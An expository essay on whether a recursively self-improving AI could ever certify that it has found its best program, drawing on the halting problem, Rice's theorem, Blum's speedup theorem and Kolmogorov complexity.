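# Whether a self-improving AI can ever know it has reached its best algorithm

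## What a best algorithm is, and what knowing it would take

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which a software system rewrites its own program, including the part that looks for improvements. Programmers have long written software that tunes itself, but Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves the word "recursive" for a system that also "gets better at getting better". Suppose such a system has been running for a year. In the first months it found many rewrites that made it faster, but it has since tried several billion more and none has helped. Someone, or the system itself, now has to decide whether to continue the search. Further search is wasted if the present program is the best possible, but stopping is a serious mistake if the search would soon have found a program a thousand times faster. Could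 the system ever know which situation it is in?

Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimiser, a program that makes source code faster, running on its own source code. The first pass might gain 20%, the next 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero. At that point the optimiser's built-in methods can find no further improvement, but a different method might still find a great deal.

### Programs, tasks and running time

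The theorems that bear on this question use a precise definition of a program. The standard model is the Turing machine, which has a finite set of internal states, a tape of cells as long as the work requires, and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time. Its program is a finite table that specifies, for each state and symbol, what the head writes, where it moves and which state comes next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, this simple model is enough because every rival definition of computation from the 1930s turned out to be equivalent to it. Since the table is a finite string of symbols, one program can be the input of another. Turing used this fact to construct a universal machine, which runs any program on any input. Self-rewriting software depends on the same fact, since it must read, alter and run its own program as text.

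A task fixes which output is right for each input, and many programs can do the same task. A program's running time is a function t(n), the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length n. The growth rate of t(n) is usually what matters most. By the Stanford Encyclopedia's figures, a modern computer completes 17n steps in under a minute even when n is a billion, but a program that needs 2ⁿ steps will not finish within a human lifetime on some inputs of length one hundred.

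### Why "best" needs four specifications

"The best program" has no meaning until someone fixes the task, the measure, the machine and the margin.

The task has to be specified first, because general ability is not a single task. Yampolskiy asks how to rank two systems when one plays better chess and the other plays better poker. Without a rule for weighing the games against each other, neither system is an improvement on the other.

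An algorithm can be judged by its running time, memory use, error rate or program length, and these measures conflict. Vadhan (2013) points out in *Lecture 19* of a Harvard course on computation that, for any limit k, some program handles every input up to length k in the time it takes to read it, because it contains a table of the answers. For yes-or-no questions about strings of zeros and ones up to length 100, the table has about 2¹⁰¹ entries, so the program is as fast as possible on those inputs but impractically long. Because a table can cover any finite set of inputs, theorists compare programs on all but finitely many inputs.

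The choice of machine changes the ranking too. Loyola Marymount University's *Complexity Theory* lists the number of tapes, random access to memory and parallelism as factors that affect running time. The lecture notes *Time Complexity* describe a task that a two-tape machine can do in time proportional to the input length n, but a one-tape machine cannot. The slowdown is limited, since a one-tape machine can imitate a machine with several tapes in roughly the square of its running time. The choice of machine does not affect whether a task is possible at all.

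The definition of a best algorithm also needs a margin, meaning how much faster a rival must be to count as better. Counting any speedup as better is useless for Turing machines because of the linear speedup theorem. If a machine does a task in t(n) steps on inputs of length n, where t(n) is at least n, then for any fraction ε between 0 and 1, another machine does the same task in at most ε·t(n) + n steps. The extra n steps are for reading the input.

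Vadhan's proof builds a new machine with a larger alphabet, in which one symbol stands for a block of c old symbols. The new machine first copies the input in compressed form. It then takes four steps to read the current block and the block on either side. The old machine's head cannot leave those three blocks within c steps, so they contain everything that could affect those steps. The new machine takes four more steps to write the result and reposition its head, so eight of its steps replace c of the old machine's. Including the copying, the total is at most (10/c)·t(n) + n steps on long inputs, and choosing c to be at least 10/ε gives the theorem.

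A millionfold speedup by this method needs blocks of ten million symbols. If the old alphabet had two symbols, the new one has at least 2 to the power of ten million, a number about three million digits long, and the machine's table needs entries for all of them. Vadhan compares the trick to moving from 8-bit to 64-bit processors, because the speedup comes from more powerful hardware, which the theory does not count against the algorithm.

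Theorists ignore constant factors when they compare programs, because otherwise no Turing machine that takes much longer than reading its input would be the best. They write g = O(f) when some constant c exists such that g(n) is at most c·f(n) for all sufficiently large n, and they count a program as optimal if no rival beats it by more than a constant factor on long inputs. Course notes from St. Francis Xavier University compare a machine that takes 10n + 50 steps with one that takes 0.001n² + 20n + 5. The first is slower on inputs up to length 4 and faster on all longer ones. At length one million it is about a hundred times faster, and the ratio keeps growing.

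Ignoring constant factors, as O notation does, suits theory better than practice. Yampolskiy warns that the hidden constants can reverse the ranking of two programs at the input sizes people use. A rewrite that cut an AI company's computing bill by nine tenths would be a major success for the company, but O notation would not count it as an improvement. A proof that a program is optimal up to a constant factor can therefore leave room for every improvement its owner would care about.

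### Four separate questions

Once those specifications are in place, the question about the stalled system divides into four. Does a best program exist? Can a search find it? Can anyone certify it by establishing that it is correct and that no program beats it by more than the margin? How much better is the best program than the one now running? Arguments about self-improvement often shift between these questions, but answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others, as an invented task illustrates.

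Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ when k is greater than 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a Turing machine that searches systematically for a counterexample and halts only if it finds one. Suppose the task is to determine, given an input of length n, whether this machine halts within its first 2ⁿ steps. The obvious program runs the machine for that long and reports whether it halted, which takes about 2ⁿ steps. Suppose also that a self-improving system was given this task in 1990, when the theorem was still unproved.

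In 1990, the system could have proved that a vastly faster program existed, one that runs in constant rather than exponential time. If the searcher never halts, a program that always answers "no" in a single step is correct. If it halts at some step s, a program need only check whether the input has at least log₂ s symbols, which takes a fixed number of steps however long the input is. Finding the program would also have been easy, since "always answer no" is among the first programs a search through short programs would produce. But even with the ideal program in storage, the system would have had no grounds for switching to it, because there was no proof that it was correct until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the mid-1990s.

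Adding two n-digit numbers is an easier case. A correct program has to read all the digits, which takes at least n steps, and the schoolbook method takes a small multiple of n on a machine with two tapes, so it can be sped up by at most a constant factor. At the other extreme, by Blum's speedup theorem, some tasks have no best program. How much an algorithm can still improve matters most in arguments about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI.

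### The halting problem

The 1990 system had no way to tell whether one particular program ever halts. Turing proved that no program can determine this for all programs. If one could, there would be a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs whether p halts on x. H could then be used to write another program, D. Given a program p, D runs H to check whether p halts when its input is its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". When D is run on its own text, it therefore halts if H outputs that it doesn't, and loops if H outputs that it halts. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

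If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that it does, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will never halt.

A real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually halt or return to an earlier state. Waiting to see which happens could take impractically long, because a machine with a million on-off components has 2 to the power of a million possible states.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

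A self-rewriting system must check that a proposed rewrite still does the task, which is a more specific question than whether a program halts. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that questions of this kind are undecidable, as the halting problem is. The result covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends on what a program computes and not on how its text looks. No procedure that always finishes can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

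If a checker could tell, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly, it could also be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, we could write a new program that first runs p on x, discards the result, and then sorts its list by some reliable method. The new program sorts correctly exactly when p halts on x, so checking it would tell us whether p halts. The same argument applies to tasks other than sorting.

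Rice's theorem does not cover running time, which depends on how a program works and not on the function it computes. Some questions about running time are easy to answer. As Arbital's *Rice's Theorem* points out, we can learn whether a program halts within five steps on a given input by running it for five steps. But Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, shows that no algorithm can check, for every machine with several tapes, whether it always finishes within n + 1 steps, or within any more generous limit T(n). Given a program H, Gajser builds a machine that simulates H for n + 1 steps on an input of length n. If H halts in that time, the machine loops forever; otherwise it stops. The machine therefore keeps to the limit exactly when H never halts. Gajser also proves that no algorithm can recognise which machines run in polynomial time. Asperti (2008),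 in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, adds that no procedure can even answer "yes" for all the polynomial-time programs while giving no answer for the rest.

### What Rice's theorem allows

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it leaves open right answers about any number of particular programs. Rice wrote in 1953, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Yampolskiy, discussing searches through the space of all programs, cites the theorem as an obstacle to testing whether redesigned code is very intelligent, but concedes that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that compilers and other tools can automatically analyse most programs that programmers or students write. Gajser's result also has exceptions, since an algorithm can check whether a single-tape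 machine keeps to a limit of the form Cn + D.

A certifier is a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects each proposed rewrite of a self-improving system. It is sound if it never accepts a non-improvement and complete if it never rejects an improvement. If any program can be proposed, no certifier is both sound and complete. Every certifier must then make infinitely many mistakes, since a programmer could correct a finite number by adding a list of them to the certifier, which would make it perfect. Baldan and Ranzato (2021) prove a related result for a wide class of program properties in *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*: any test that always finishes and accepts every program with the property also accepts infinitely many programs without it.

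Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a certifier that rejects every rewrite is sound. A useful certifier accepts some good rewrites and rejects others. How many good ones it rejects depends on which rewrites the system proposes, and Rice's theorem gives no estimate of that number.

### Formal proof systems

The usual way to build a sound certifier is to require a proof that each rewrite is an improvement. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a program can check whether a given text is a proof. A program can also list every theorem by generating all strings in order of length and keeping the conclusions of those that are valid proofs. This search will eventually find a proof that a rewrite is an improvement if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever without showing that there is none.

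The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines two properties of such systems. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if it proves one or the other for every statement. (Completeness means something different for a certifier.) Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system able to carry out a modest amount of arithmetic is complete. A version of this result follows from the halting problem. Suppose a formal system proved only true statements and, for every program that never halts, proved that it never halts. Then one could determine whether any program halts by running it while listing the system's theorems, until either the program halted or a proof appeared that it never would. But Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. So for every formal system that proves only truths,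 there is a program that runs forever but that the system cannot prove runs forever.

If such a program replaces the Fermat searcher in the invented task, "Always answer no" is again correct and takes one step, but no search through that system's proofs, however long, will find one that certifies the switch from the exponential program. A stronger formal system may contain such a proof. One can also add the missing statement as an axiom, but the certificate is then only as reliable as the reasons for believing the axiom.

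## Tasks on which every program can be beaten

Addition has a best program, up to a constant factor, but some tasks have none. Blum (1967), in *A machine-independent theory of the complexity of recursive functions*, proved that for some tasks, every correct program can be replaced by another correct program that is vastly faster on all but finitely many inputs. The same is true of the faster program, so the sequence of improvements never ends.

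### Blum's axioms and the speedup theorem

Blum's proof does not depend on the kind of computer, or on whether cost means time or memory. It starts from a numbered list of all programs and makes two assumptions about Φᵢ(x), the cost of running program i on input x:

1. Φᵢ(x) is defined exactly when program i halts on x.
2. Some algorithm can determine, for any i, x and m, whether Φᵢ(x) equals m.

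The number of steps satisfies both axioms, since we can check whether a program takes exactly m steps by running it for m steps. Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, give two measures that fail. A measure that assigns zero to every computation breaks the first axiom, because it gives a value even to a program that never halts. A measure that is zero when the program halts and undefined otherwise satisfies the first axiom but not the second, because checking whether it is zero would solve the halting problem. They also show that a computable function links any two measures that obey the axioms, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other. This is why a speedup theorem proved for memory on one machine carries over to time on another.

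The theorem begins with a choice of how large the gain should be. Let R be any computable function with R(t) greater than t, such as 2ᵗ. Then there is a computable function f such that every program i for f has a rival program j for f with

R(Φⱼ(x)) ≤ Φᵢ(x) for all but finitely many x.

With R(t) = 2ᵗ, the rival's running time is at most the base-2 logarithm of the original's. If the original takes a billion steps, the rival takes no more than about thirty. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) has a version of the theorem in which f gives only yes-or-no answers, so the long running times do not come from writing out long outputs.

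Ignoring constant factors deals with the linear speedup theorem, but some tasks still have no best program. For any computable margin, however large, there are tasks for which no program is the best to within that margin. The margin must be fixed before the task is chosen. Calude, Istrate and Zimand (1992) observe in *Recursive Baire Classification and Speedable Functions* that no single task that a program can always finish has speedups of every computable size, because one could take a program for it and demand a gain larger than that program's entire running time.

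### How the proof works

van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, complained that no easy proof existed and offered a "three-line" one. Its idea is easiest to follow with R(t) = 2ᵗ. Let T(x) be a tower of x twos, so that T(0) = 1, T(1) = 2, T(2) = 4, T(3) = 16, and in general T(x) is 2 to the power of T(x−1). Number the programs from 0, and give program i an allowance of T(x−i) steps on every input x from i onwards. Program 0 has the largest allowance, program 1 the next largest, and so on.

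To compute f(x), we run programs 0 to x on input x, each for its allowance. The first time a program finishes within its allowance, we cancel it and ignore it on all larger inputs. To find out which programs have already been cancelled, we rerun them on the smaller inputs. If we cancel any programs at x, f(x) is one more than the largest of their outputs. Otherwise, f(x) is 0. Like the program D in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, f is defined to disagree with certain programs, in this case the ones that are too fast.

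A program that we cancel cannot compute f, since it gives the wrong answer on the input where we cancelled it. So if program i computes f, it must exceed its allowance of T(x−i) steps on every input x from i onwards.

But for any number k, some program computes f in about T(x−k) steps. Nearly all the work of computing f from its definition goes into running the first few programs, which have the largest allowances. Since we cancel each program at most once, we never cancel any of the first k programs after some input v. A faster program can store the values of f up to v in a table and skip the first k programs for larger inputs. The largest allowance it still has to run is then T(x−k).

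Any program for f, say program i, needs more than T(x−i) steps. A rival that ignores programs 0 to i needs about T(x−i−1) steps, which is the promised exponential gain because T(x−i) is 2 to the power of T(x−i−1). The rival also has some overhead, since it has to simulate many programs on many inputs, but ignoring one more program makes up for this because an extra exponential soon outgrows any such factor. Hartmanis and Hopcroft avoid most of this bookkeeping by measuring memory instead of time, because successive simulations can reuse the same tape.

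### A worked example

The table gives the running times, excluding overhead, of the first few programs in the sequence. It assumes that inputs 5 and 6 lie beyond the part each program has stored.

| Programs ignored | Steps on input x | Steps at x = 5 | Steps at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | T(x) | 2 to the power of 65,536 | 2 to the power of the number on the left |
| first 1 | T(x−1) | 65,536 | 2 to the power of 65,536 |
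| first 2 | T(x−2) | 16 | 65,536 |
| first 3 | T(x−3) | 4 | 16 |
| first 4 | T(x−4) | 2 | 4 |

The direct computation at x = 5 takes 2^65,536 steps, a number with 19,729 digits, so no physical machine could finish it. A laptop could run 65,536 steps in well under a millisecond. The two programs differ only in the information about whether program 0 ever finishes within its allowance and, if it does, on which input.

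At x = 5 the improvements soon run out, as they must on any single input, because the number of steps is a positive whole number and cannot keep falling forever. At x = 100 the same four improvements still leave a number of steps equal to a tower of 96 twos. After any number of improvements, there are inputs on which the next one is still astronomically large.

Faster hardware does not change this. Hartmanis and Hopcroft compare an unimaginably fast computer with one that performs a single operation every hundred years. Some computable function relates the running times of the two machines. If R grows faster than that function, then by the theorem there is a task where, for any program on the fast machine, another program on the slow machine finishes sooner on all large enough inputs.

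### Why nobody can compute the faster program

A self-improving system would need to find the faster program, but the proof shows only that one exists. The difficulty is finding the input v, because to fill in the table, the system has to know which of the first k programs will ever finish within their allowances. A program that has exceeded its allowance on the first billion inputs may still meet it on the next one. As with the halting problem, waiting can show that we must cancel a program, but never that we won't have to. Van Emde Boas remarks that newcomers to the proof often think it gives a method for speeding programs up, because they overlook that nobody ever constructs the right table.

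The missing information can be very small. Van Emde Boas notes that instead of a table, the faster program could store just the number of programs among the first k that we ever cancel. It would check those k programs until it had counted that many cancellations, then stop checking them. For k = 10, the number is between 0 and 10, so the right program is one of eleven that anyone could write down today. If the stored number is too low, the program stops checking too soon and gives some wrong answers. If it is too high, the program never stops checking, so it stays correct but gains no speed.

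This explains why one construction fails, but some other method might work. A corollary in Blum's 1967 paper partly rules this out. If R is large enough and f has speedups of size R, no algorithm can list programs for f that include an R-faster alternative to each program for f.

To prove this, suppose an algorithm lists correct programs for f. We can then write a program, q, that runs this algorithm and starts each program on the list as it appears. q gives half of its time to the first program, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on, and stops as soon as any of them produces an answer. If a program on the list takes t steps on a long input, q takes at most a fixed multiple of t, plus the time spent switching between programs. So q is a program for f, and no program on the list is much faster.

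Blum concluded in 1967 that no algorithm could turn every program for f into a faster one, but according to van Emde Boas, his argument was mistaken. If such an algorithm existed, applying it repeatedly to some starting program would produce a list of programs, which we could combine into a program q as before. But neither q nor the still faster program that the algorithm would make from q is on the list, so there is no contradiction with the corollary. In *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms*, Blum (1971) admitted the error and gave a correct proof that if R is large enough, no algorithm can turn every program for f into an R-faster one. The condition on R matters because an algorithm can produce small gains such as the linear speedup.

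### Size, exceptions and errors

If an algorithm could compute a maximum size for the faster program from the slower one, the system would have only finitely many candidates to consider. The counting method does give such a limit, but the new program remains slow until the last cancellation, which may come at any input. The program with the full table is fast on practically every input, but nobody can predict how large the table has to be.

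Van Emde Boas reports a theorem by Claus-Peter Schnorr showing that this trade-off is unavoidable. For large enough R, no algorithm can compute, for every program for f, a number h such that an R-faster program for f is among the first h programs on the list and fails to be R-faster on at most h inputs. In *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, Helm and Young constructed functions with a stronger kind of speedup, for which no computable function of the slower program bounds even the size of the faster one.

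Similarly, according to a review of *On recursive bounds for the exceptional values in speed-up* (1994), no algorithm can compute, from the slower program alone, an input beyond which the speedup is certain to hold. An algorithm can do this if it is given the faster program. Someone deciding whether to keep looking for the faster program therefore could not work out beforehand when it would start to run faster.

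If the system can tolerate a few wrong answers, however, we can leave the table in the fast program for f empty, so that the program ignores the first k programs from the start. It still runs in about T(x−k) steps. It can be wrong only on inputs where we would have cancelled one of those k programs, and there are at most k of these. We can write this program for any k, but nobody can compute a list of the inputs on which it fails.

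Van Emde Boas calls a faster program that gives finitely many wrong answers a pseudo-speedup. In 1971 Blum proved that an algorithm can find pseudo-speedups of any sufficiently large computable size whenever every program for the task has one. The new program searches for a faster program while it answers, and it gives only finitely many wrong answers before it finds one. The obstacle on Blum's tasks is therefore requiring a program to be both faster and completely correct.

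### A ceiling on a task that has none

Suppose a self-improving system for f starts from a program p₀ and produces p₁, p₂ and so on, possibly for ever, and that all these programs are correct. They form a list generated by an algorithm, which is also how *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) models an AI's proposed rewrites. Blum's corollary applies to any such list. Running all the programs in parallel gives a single program q that is about as fast as any of them, and by the speedup theorem f has another program, g, that is exponentially faster than q. On long enough inputs, g takes about the logarithm of the time that any given program on the list takes. The system will never produce g or any program close to it in speed, however long it runs.

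Letting the system rewrite the part of itself that looks for improvements makes no difference. If it receives nothing from outside, the text of the first version determines every later one, so a single algorithm still generates the full list of its outputs. An outside source of true information could raise the limit on how far the system can improve. For example, if the system were told how many of the first thousand programs we ever cancel, it could ignore all thousand.

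For the tower task, we can estimate the system's limit. Suppose q is number m on the list of all programs. Since q computes f, it takes more than T(x−m) steps. No output of the system can run in T(x−m−1) steps, because q would then be nearly as fast, which contradicts its lower bound. A system that starts from the direct program, which takes T(x) steps, can therefore make at most about m successive exponential improvements, although the task allows infinitely many.

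The number m depends only on the system's own text and the few extra lines that run its outputs in parallel. If the programs are listed in order of length and q is one kilobyte long, or 8,000 bits, m could be as large as 2 to the power of 8,001, a number with 2,409 digits. The argument proves that the ceiling exists but gives no reason to expect the system to reach it soon. The system might get stuck much earlier for other reasons.

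The same reasoning applies to proofs, because an algorithm that lists a formal system's theorems also lists every program the system proves correct for f. If the system proves only truths, all these programs are correct, and f has a program exponentially faster than every one of them. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids Blum's theorem by comparing his algorithm only with programs that have a correctness proof.

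### Artificial tasks and distant inputs

Nobody would want to compute f for its own sake, since Blum's method builds it only to rule out fast programs. According to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), it is widely thought that no natural problem has this kind of speedup and that natural problems generally have a best program, up to a constant factor. This has not been proved, but there is little evidence against it.

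Many tasks do have best programs. Hartmanis and Hopcroft describe a result showing that, for every sufficiently large running time, some task can be done in that time but not much faster. *Fundamentals of Computing* relates these tasks to Blum's through the compression theorem, which in its general form assigns every yes-or-no task a computable function that marks the limit on how fast its programs can be. On Blum's tasks, programs approach this limit but never reach it.

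Calude and colleagues asked whether functions with speedup are rare. They count a set of functions as small if an algorithm can extend any finite list of values into a longer list that fits no function in the set. The set of functions with speedup is not small, because under a suitable complexity measure, changing finitely many values of a function does not destroy its speedup. Any finite list of values is therefore the beginning of some function with speedup, so no finite set of examples of a task can show that the task has a best program. This is limited evidence that speedup is common, because the same argument shows that the set of functions computable in polynomial time is not small either. The functions that people want to compute are also not a typical sample of all functions.

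A more practical objection is that the gains may begin only at inputs too large to matter. Hartmanis and Hopcroft concede that a programmer usually cares about one input or a limited range of inputs, rather than all but finitely many inputs. Van Emde Boas points out that a program that becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless in practice. A fastest program always exists for any limited range, though it may be an impractically long table of answers. Blum's theorem therefore does not rule out a best program for a company that will only ever run its software on inputs below a known size.

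### Natural tasks without a best program

Some useful tasks come closer to Blum's than this suggests, though each falls short of the full theorem. The best-known example is multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen introduced a faster kind of method, which takes a rule for multiplying small matrices with fewer multiplications and applies it repeatedly to the blocks of a large one. Each such rule gives a running time of about n raised to some exponent, which researchers try to make as small as possible.

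Coppersmith and Winograd (1982), in *On the Asymptotic Complexity of Matrix Multiplication*, proved that any such algorithm can be improved, so no single algorithm attains the lowest possible exponent. They used this result to build an algorithm that brought the known upper bound on the exponent below 2.495548.

The gains are small compared with Blum's. Lowering the exponent by 0.01 saves only about 13% of the steps when n is a million, but the speedup grows without limit as n increases, so it counts as an improvement even if constant factors are ignored. The theorem covers only algorithms that apply one fixed rule at every size, not programs that switch to better rules as the matrices grow.

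Monroe (2009), in *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability*, reports that some researchers suspect a slight speedup for the general task of matrix multiplication and for multiplying whole numbers. One reason is that people keep finding new algorithms, of which Monroe counts about 18 for matrices and 13 for whole numbers. This record is weak evidence that the improvements never end, since people could also find many algorithms for a task before reaching its best one.

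The evidence is firmer for a weaker kind of speedup, in which the rival is much faster on infinitely many inputs but not on nearly all of them. If the two programs run side by side, the combination is never much slower than the original. Van Emde Boas describes a case that rests on no unproved assumption. The task is to determine whether a regular expression, a pattern like those used in a text editor's search box, fails to match at least one string of symbols. If patterns can include a squaring operation, which stands for two copies of a sub-pattern in a row, the task requires memory that grows exponentially with the length of the pattern.

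The proof that this task has speedups starts from an artificial task. Each input is the text of a program, a separator, and any further text. The right answer is "yes" if the program, when run on that input, either exceeds a certain memory limit or answers "no". Suppose program y does this task correctly and is given an input that begins with its own text. If y stayed within the limit, its answer would be wrong, because the right answer would be "yes" if y answered "no", and "no" if y answered "yes". So y must exceed the limit on every such input, and the right answer is always "yes". A rival program can check whether the input begins with the text of y, answer "yes" immediately if it does, and run y otherwise.

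Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer translated such artificial tasks into questions about regular expressions in a way that preserves the speedup. Every program for the regular-expression task therefore uses exponential memory on infinitely many patterns that another program can handle with very little. Similar results hold for some decidable branches of mathematics, including the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication.

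In the artificial task, the rival can be computed from the text of the original program. A self-improving system could therefore keep making real improvements forever, but each would help only with inputs that mention one earlier version of the program. The largest number of steps the program takes on inputs of a given length might never fall.

Monroe proposes that something similar happens on a large class of important problems. One of them is to confirm that a program N, run on input x, does not accept within t steps, where N can make guesses and accepts if any series of guesses succeeds. Monroe's condition is that every correct program M for this task has some N and x for which N never accepts, but M's running time grows faster than any polynomial in t. If this holds, we can improve on M with a program that answers immediately when given that N and x and otherwise runs M. The new program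 is never much slower than M and is far faster on infinitely many inputs, one for each t. The condition applies to the new program too, so it can be improved in the same way.

Like "always answer no" in the Fermat example, the new program is better because it has one more true fact built in, that a certain N never accepts a certain x. There is always another such fact to add, because no algorithm can list them all. If Monroe's condition holds, the same kind of speedup exists for every known coNP-complete problem, such as checking that a logical formula is true whatever values its variables take.

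But the condition implies that P is not equal to NP, which nobody has proved. P is not equal to NP if some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (Monroe, 2023) extends the idea from programs to proofs. It shows that for any sentence a formal system cannot prove, it is hard to confirm that the sentence has no proof of length t. This result assumes that no proof system for logical formulas is optimal, which Monroe's earlier paper shows is equivalent to the condition on programs.

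## Why the shortest program cannot be recognised

Blum's tasks have no fastest program, but any task that a program can do has a shortest program, because program lengths are whole numbers. A system looking for the shortest program that prints a given file has a finite list of candidates, since it need only consider programs shorter than its current one. It may already have the shortest program in storage, but the difficulty is showing that no shorter program prints the file.

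### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. A string of a million zeros has a low K, because a program of a few dozen characters can print it. The same is true of the first million digits of pi. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

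A string's complexity K depends on the machine that runs the programs, but only up to a constant, because a universal machine can run any other universal machine's programs through an interpreter of fixed length (Legg, 2006, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*). If the interpreter takes 50,000 bits, switching machines raises the complexity of any string by at most 50,000 bits. This hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it makes the complexity of a 20-bit string nearly meaningless.

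The definition also extends to a program's behaviour, whose complexity is the length of the shortest program that behaves the same way on every input.

### Why no program can compute K

The proof adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the smallest whole number not nameable in fewer than twelve words". English has only finitely many phrases of fewer than twelve words, so some numbers have no such name, and one of them is the smallest. But the phrase itself names that number in eleven words. The vagueness of "nameable" might explain this contradiction. The proof instead uses programs that print strings, which are precisely defined, so the contradiction there must have another cause.

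Suppose a program C could compute K(x) for every string x. We could then write a program B that goes through strings in order of length, uses C to compute the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. Such a string exists, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits. B consists of C, a few extra lines, and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. If C is 50,000 bits long, B is only slightly longer, yet it prints a string that no program under a million bits can print.

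If C is longer than a million bits, we can replace a million with a larger number N. Writing N into B takes only about log₂ N bits, so B is shorter than N bits when N is large enough. The same contradiction follows, so C cannot exist.

### Upper bounds that keep improving

A program can still approximate K(x) from above. It starts with a program that contains x and prints it, which gives an upper bound slightly greater than the length of x. It then works in rounds, running the first s programs for s steps each in round s. Whenever a program shorter than the current bound halts with output x, its length becomes the new bound.

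The record must eventually reach K(x), because the shortest program for x halts after finitely many steps and the search will get that far. But there is no sign when this happens, because some shorter programs will still be running and any of them might yet halt with output x. Theorists call a quantity limit-computable if a sequence of guesses eventually settles on it in this way, without a signal that it has.

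As on Blum's tasks, knowing a single number would let us recognise when the search is over. If we knew how many of the programs shorter than the current record ever halt, we could run them all until that many had halted and ignore the rest, which never will. For a record of n bits, this number fits in n bits. No algorithm can compute it for every n, because K would then be computable.

The Hutter Prize, which rewards people for compressing a fixed extract from Wikipedia, is a practical example of improving upper bounds. Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Awarded for Even Smaller Data Compression Milestone* reports that Kaido Orav improved the record by 1.38% in February 2024, six months after the previous winner. Each record is a new upper bound on the complexity of the extract, but nobody knows how far the minimum lies below it. Even a long wait without a new record would not show that the minimum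 had been reached.

### Elegant programs

Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, calls a program elegant if no shorter program has the same output. There are infinitely many elegant programs, because every string is the output of at least one. Chaitin proved that a formal system with no false theorems can prove only finitely many of them elegant.

To see why, suppose that a formal system could prove arbitrarily long programs elegant. Let B be a program that lists the system's theorems until it finds one stating that some program p, longer than B, is elegant. B then runs p and prints its output. B has the same output as p but is shorter, so p is not elegant and the system has proved a falsehood. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove any program longer than B elegant, and only finitely many programs are B's length or shorter.

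The length of B is a constant plus the length of the formal system, written as a program that lists its theorems. The usual axioms of set theory, which are enough to derive nearly everything mathematicians prove, fit on a page. With those axioms, B would probably be a few kilobytes long at most, which is shorter than most useful software. Further axioms raise the limit only in proportion to their own length. For instance, adding an axiom that a certain million-bit program is elegant would make the system about a million bits longer.

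Allowing a margin does not remove the limit either. To prove that p is within 1,000 bits of the shortest length, a system has to prove that no program more than 1,000 bits shorter has the same output. B could search for proofs of that kind instead, so the limit rises by only about 1,000 bits. Allowing a program up to twice the shortest length roughly doubles the limit.

It is much easier to prove that a program is not elegant. Once we find a shorter program, we can run both and compare their outputs. A self-improving system can therefore certify every reduction in length that it finds, but for programs beyond a certain length it can never certify that no reduction remains. This check works only for programs that take no input and produce a single output. If a program has to answer correctly on infinitely many inputs, Rice's theorem limits how well any procedure can check the shorter program.

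There is sometimes good evidence, short of proof, that a program is close to the shortest. Suppose x records a million fair coin tosses. The chance that any program more than 20 bits shorter than x prints it is less than one in a million. Someone who knows where x came from can therefore be almost certain that a program that just contains x and prints it is close to the shortest. The same is true of nearly all million-bit strings, but a system with a limit of a few kilobytes cannot prove it for any of them. The argument from chance does not apply to the text of a working program, which is far from random.

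### What a time limit changes

These results depend on allowing programs to run for any length of time. If we count only programs that print x within t steps, the shortest one becomes computable. We run every program shorter than the current one for t steps and see which print x. A program that is still running after t steps doesn't count, so its later output cannot change the result. A complete record of the search also proves that the chosen program is the shortest within the limit, though a shorter one might print x in t + 1 steps.

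The time this search takes grows exponentially with program length, because there are about 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, but a computer that tested a billion programs a second would need about 40 trillion years to try every program shorter than that. Nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible. If P were equal to NP, a fast method would exist for any limit t that is polynomial in the length of x.

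The Hutter Prize limits the running time and memory of its entries, so an exhaustive search could in principle find the smallest possible entry. The search is hopeless in practice because the winning entries are more than 100 million bytes long.

### How complex a general predictor must be

Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, applied these ideas to prediction. One program generates an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and another, the predictor, guesses each digit from the earlier digits. The predictor must always halt with a guess. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if nobody can tell when it has reached that point. Legg lets predictors use unlimited time, memory and data.

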